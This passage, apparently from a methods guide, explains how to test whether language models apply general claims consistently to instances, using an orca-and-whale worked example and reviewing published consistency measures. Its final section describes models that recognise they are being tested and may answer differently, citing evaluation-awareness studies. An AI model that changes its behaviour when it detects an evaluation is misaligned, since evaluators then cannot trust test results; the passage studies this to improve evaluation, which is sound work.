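On this comparison, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Some of the surplus may come from models that misread "disagree", and Braun tried only one wording of each form. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume a bias in either direction. She can estimate it for her own questions:

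bias = (share of "yes" to the question + share of "yes" to its negation) / 2 − 1/2

A positive result means the model leans towards "yes", which can hide conflicts because it will accept instances it would otherwise deny. A lean towards "no" can make it deny instances for reasons unrelated to whales.

### Comparing conflicts with noise

It is tempting to fail a model if it denies even one instance of a claim it has accepted, since one counterexample refutes a universal claim. But suppose a model accepts every instance, except that each answer has an independent 5% chance of coming out wrong. With 20 instances, the chance of at least one denial is

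1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The model would fail about 64% of the time despite having no settled view that conflicts with its general claim. With 100 instances it would fail more than 99% of the time, so the result depends heavily on how many questions the evaluator asks. The model would also get the same pass-or-fail score as one that denies the same instance every time.

A better score subtracts the noise:

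excess conflict = conflict rate − noise rate

The conflict rate is the share of answers that deny the instance, and the noise rate is the share that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question. Both rates cover only instances where the model usually accepts the general claim and the membership premise. The excess is the conflict rate minus the noise rate. A model that slips at random on 5% of answers has a conflict rate of 5% and a noise rate of 5%, so its excess is zero. A model that always denies the same 5% of instances, and never slips, also has a conflict rate of 5%, but its noise rate is zero, so its excess is 5 points.

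The evaluator should use half of the runs to find the usual answer and the other half to calculate the rates. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question at random and gives "no" in six of ten runs. If she used the same ten runs for both purposes, "no" would be the usual answer, the conflict rate would be 60% and the noise rate 40%, an excess of 20 points due only to chance. With separate halves, both rates would average 50%.

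When a model gives probabilities, the evaluator can use the credence shortfall, max(0, u + f − 1 − g), where u is the model's credence in the general claim, f its credence in the membership premise and g its credence in the instance. The evaluator should average each credence over repeated runs before calculating the shortfall, because otherwise noise can look like incoherence. Suppose u and f are always 0.9, while g is 0.7 in half the runs and 0.9 in the rest. The averages are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which are coherent and give a shortfall of 0. Calculating the shortfall separately for each run would give 0.1 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05.

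Paleka and colleagues also allow for noise. They point out that nobody would discard an election model for giving a candidate 48% in one run and 50% in another. For one of their measures, they imagine a coherent forecaster who estimates every probability by sampling the same model of the world, then calculate how many standard deviations the actual forecasts lie from that forecaster's.

Paleka and colleagues also object to scores that only add and subtract probabilities, as the credence shortfall does. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial is off by 0.1, and so is one who gives 0.89 and 0.01. The second pair is worse, because 0.89 for the claim leaves 0.11 for its denial, eleven times the stated figure. They instead use the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, which is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The simple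 shortfall is easier to interpret, but it can mislead when comparing credences near 0 or 1 with credences near the middle.

### A worked test

In this invented example, an evaluator runs the protocol and asks each question in 20 separate conversations. The model always accepts the general claim and always agrees that a single exception would make it false. It usually accepts each membership premise. The table shows its answers about the instances.

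| Instance | Says it is a whale (of 20) | Denies land-living ancestors, first 10 runs | Denies them, last 10 runs | Last 10 runs that differ from the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue whale | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue whales that feed off Sri Lanka | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sperm whale | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solitary old male sperm whales near Antarctica | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cachalot (another name for the sperm whale) | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
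| Narwhal | 19 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Orca | 18 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Killer whale | 17 | 9 | 8 | 2 |

In the first ten runs, the model usually denies the instance for the orca and the killer whale and accepts the other six. In the last ten runs, 20 of the 80 answers are denials, a conflict rate of 25%, and 6 differ from the usual answer, a noise rate of 7.5%. The excess is 17.5 percentage points.

All of the average excess comes from the orca under its two names, where the conflict rate is 85% and the noise rate is 15%, a difference of 70 points. For the other six instances, both rates are 5%. If the model denied the instance about the orca only by accident, 7.5% of the time, the chance of nine or more denials in ten runs would be less than one in a billion.

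In the first control, the model answers every time that the whale shark had no land-living ancestors, so it isn't extending the property to every animal with "whale" in its name. In the second, it answers yes to the negated question about the orca in 18 of 20 runs (90%) and yes to the plain question in 2 of 20 (10%). These shares add up to 100%, so the estimated bias toward yes or no is zero.

The evaluator also collects probabilities. The averages are 0.94 for the general claim, 0.88 for the membership premise and 0.25 for the instance. Given the first two, the lowest coherent probability for the instance is 0.82, which is 0.57 higher than the model's average. The model's uncertainty about whether the orca is a whale is much too small to account for its denials of the instance.

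When all three questions come in one conversation, the model answers correctly about the orca in 19 of 20 runs. When the evaluator shows it the conflict, it withdraws the denial 15 times, the membership premise 4 times and the general claim once. When the evaluator shows it three compatible answers about the sperm whale, it changes one in only 1 of 20 runs, so most of the withdrawals aren't just a response to being questioned.

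She can now report that the model accepts the universal claim and the membership premise, firmly denies the instance in separate conversations, and usually corrects itself when it sees the answers together. The fault doesn't extend to every atypical whale, since the model didn't make this error about the narwhal. To find out whether it affects only the orca or the whole dolphin family, she would have to test other members of the family, such as pilot whales.

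### What each pattern of results supports

If a model fails only when the claims are in separate contexts, as in the worked test, this suggests that it can make the inference but doesn't combine the relevant facts when it sees only the particular question. The fragmentation view of belief predicts this pattern, but trouble retrieving a learned fact would also produce it. The evaluator can narrow down the cause by supplying each premise separately. If "The orca is a whale" corrects the answer, the model probably wasn't using its classification of the orca. If only the general claim corrects it, the model probably wasn't using that claim.

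If the model fails only on atypical cases, it may be judging by similarity to typical whales, or it may hold a narrower general belief than the one it states. Checking its confidence in the membership premise, such as "the orca is a whale", helps to separate these explanations from doubt about membership. If the model is only 55% confident that the orca is a whale, it has some reason to hesitate about the orca's ancestors, but at 99% it has very little. Such doubt is a less plausible explanation for failure on a narrow description of typical whales, because a phrase like "sperm whales near Antarctica" already identifies the animals as whales.

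A model may fail only when the instance uses another name for the same thing. For example, it may accept the instance for the sperm whale but deny it for the cachalot. The evaluator should then ask the model whether they are the same animal. If it answers no, it has a gap in its vocabulary, and its answers may be consistent. If it answers yes, it has supplied the missing premise, and the evaluator can treat the case like any other failure across contexts.

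The most serious result is that the model denies the particular claim with both claims in view. By then it has said that the general claim allows no exceptions and that the case belongs to the kind, so the denial can't be explained by an allowed exception or by doubt about whether the case belongs. If the model notices the contradiction and withdraws the general claim, it may be reasoning well. But if it keeps all three answers after the evaluator has pointed out that they can't all be true, it has either failed to follow a very short proof or not understood "all" in the way it claimed. The evaluator should then stop using the model's general statements to predict its answers about particular cases.

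### What published methods measure and miss

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measure what they call cross-contextual consistency. They put a neutral sentence on the same topic before a question, such as a remark about tourists visiting a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collect 30 answers without such sentences and 30 with them, and score how little the spread of answers changes.

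Their score distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among plain repeats did. On arithmetic problems, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for repeats and 50% for guessing. The advantage was small on high-school statistics, at 60% against 58%. The method is a useful addition to step 6 because a model may repeat an answer reliably only as long as nothing around the question changes. But it examines one question at a time, so it can't detect a conflict between stable answers to different questions.

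Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, compare a model's answers to different questions. They asked models which of two events came first, which of two places lay further east, or how two people in a family were related. A model's score is the smallest share of its answers that would have to change to make the whole set consistent. For instance, if a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, changing one answer is enough. Finding the true minimum takes too long for large sets, so they use an approximation that can overstate it. None of the models they tested was fully consistent. For the dates of 20 artistic works, the score was 3.7% for DeepSeek-R1, 4.2% for GPT-4o and over 50% for several smaller models.

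This score works well for dates but badly for general claims. Suppose a model accepts the claim about all whales, accepts 20 membership premises and denies 3 of the 20 instances. Changing one of the 41 answers, the one about all whales, makes the set consistent. The same change would be enough if the model had denied all 20 instances, so the score would be the same. The score also doesn't account for noise.

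*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Bonagiri, 2025) measures moral consistency with SaGE, short for Semantic Graph Entropy. A model answers five paraphrases of a moral question, such as whether to tell a friend that their partner is cheating. A prompted model infers a "rule of thumb", a short general statement about right and wrong behaviour, from each answer. Software then represents each rule as a list of numbers and calculates how similar the rules are in meaning. Bonagiri tested eleven models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest, at 0.681. The most advanced model tested was GPT-4, so the results describe older models.

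The score measures similarity and isn't a share of answers, so it doesn't support Bonagiri's conclusion that even the best models fail to reason consistently more than 30% of the time. It correlated moderately (0.59) with human judgements of whether answers were equivalent. Raising the temperature made answers to the same repeated question less consistent but hardly affected consistency across paraphrases. An evaluator should therefore measure noise between runs separately from sensitivity to wording.

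SaGE also reverses the direction of the whale test by inferring a general rule from particular answers. It does not test whether the model accepts that rule or would apply it to a new case.

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) ask a model in one prompt whether it can verify a claim and in another whether it can refute it, and take the majority answer over repeated runs. This method, which they call bilateral evaluation, shows whether the model accepts the claim, rejects it, does both or does neither. A forced yes or no would hide the last of these results. In their example, a model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery one means.

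Allen and colleagues tested six older models on 800 question-answer pairs. About 30% of the time, a model both verified and refuted the same answer. They interpret this as a real inconsistency in the model's knowledge, but a bias towards "yes" would produce the same result. On one of the two datasets, the GPT models said yes to both prompts 59% of the time and no to both only about 0.1% of the time. The Claude models said yes to both 20% of the time and no to both 30% of the time. Such a large difference between model families suggests that the result depends partly on how readily a model says "verified" or "refuted" in general.

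When Allen and colleagues excluded the cases where a model answered yes to both prompts or no to both, the remaining judgements were more accurate than ordinary true-or-false judgements. For the larger models on one dataset, the accuracy score rose from 0.63 to 0.70. But the remaining judgements covered only 59% of the questions, and the excluded questions were probably harder. Isolating the benefit of the two prompts would require scoring the ordinary method on the same 59%.

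Their demonstration with medicines comes closest to testing general claims against instances. They wrote 28 general rules about drugs, some deliberately false, and a program applied the rules to named drugs to derive 712 further statements, which GPT-4o then judged. For example, the program derived that Valium is not addictive from a false rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive, and GPT-4o refuted this. The system found 92 conflicts, but these are between the researchers' rules and the model's judgments. If an evaluator used general claims that the model had accepted instead, the same program could produce many instances for the protocol.

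The table compares how the four methods would treat a model that always answers yes about all whales, yes about the orca being a whale, and no about the orca's ancestors.

| Method | What it compares | Result for the orca answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-contextual consistency (Wu and colleagues) | Answers to one question with and without a neutral sentence in front | Full marks, if the added sentences change nothing |
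| Self-consistency score (Lin and colleagues) | A set of answers and the nearest consistent set | One answer in three has to change |
| SaGE (Bonagiri) | General rules inferred from answers to paraphrases of one question | High marks, if the paraphrases get similar answers |
| Bilateral evaluation (Allen and colleagues) | Attempts to verify and to refute one claim | No conflict, if the model only verifies the first two claims and only refutes the third |

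### Models that are consistently wrong

A model can avoid every conflict by being wrong in a uniform way. Lin and colleagues imagine a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre, which would be consistent but useless. A model that reversed the order of every pair of dates would also get a perfect score on their measure, because the reversed order would still be consistent. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can be "consistent and still wrong", and they found real questions on which models tended to give stable but wrong answers.

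This is a good reason not to substitute consistency for accuracy, but consistency still matters. A model that denies land-living ancestors to every whale is consistent, but it has a false belief that a textbook could correct. If a model instead affirms the general claim and denies it for the orca, it is inconsistent, and a user who checked only the general claim would be misled about the orca. The evaluator should report accuracy next to excess conflict. Including the whale shark also helps detect a model that attributes land-living ancestors to everything, since that model will get the whale shark wrong.

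A model can also avoid conflicts by committing itself to very little, for example by answering "I don't know" or never accepting a general claim without qualification. The evaluator should therefore report how many general claims the model accepted and how many instances remained in the score. An excess of zero across 200 instances is much stronger evidence of consistency than an excess of zero across six.

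### Models that recognise the test

Models can often detect when they are being tested, and this may change their answers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple formula applied to internal activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones to a useful degree in all six models studied.

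When questions look like a test, a model is probably more likely to change its answers about lying or private data than about whale evolution. Three related questions in a row also look like a logic exercise, which may lead a model to check its answers more carefully than usual, so single-conversation results may overstate its consistency. Asking the questions in separate conversations reduces this problem because no conversation contains the whole pattern. The evaluator can disguise the questions further by placing them inside ordinary requests, such as a request to draft a museum label about orcas.

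She can also check the transcripts for signs that the model recognised the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a rubric for this, which counts even hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about a simulated environment. She could then compare the conflict rate in conversations with such remarks to the rate in the others. Equal rates wouldn't rule out an effect of recognition, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

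*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two studies from the same year that make a model's remarks about being tested harder to interpret. Knecht and colleagues found that such remarks make little difference to what reasoning models then do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model may therefore say often that it suspects a test and still answer as it usually would. If the particular case concerns the model's own conduct, such as whether it would reveal a customer's address, the evaluator should also compare its answers with what it does in real use, as far as privacy allows.
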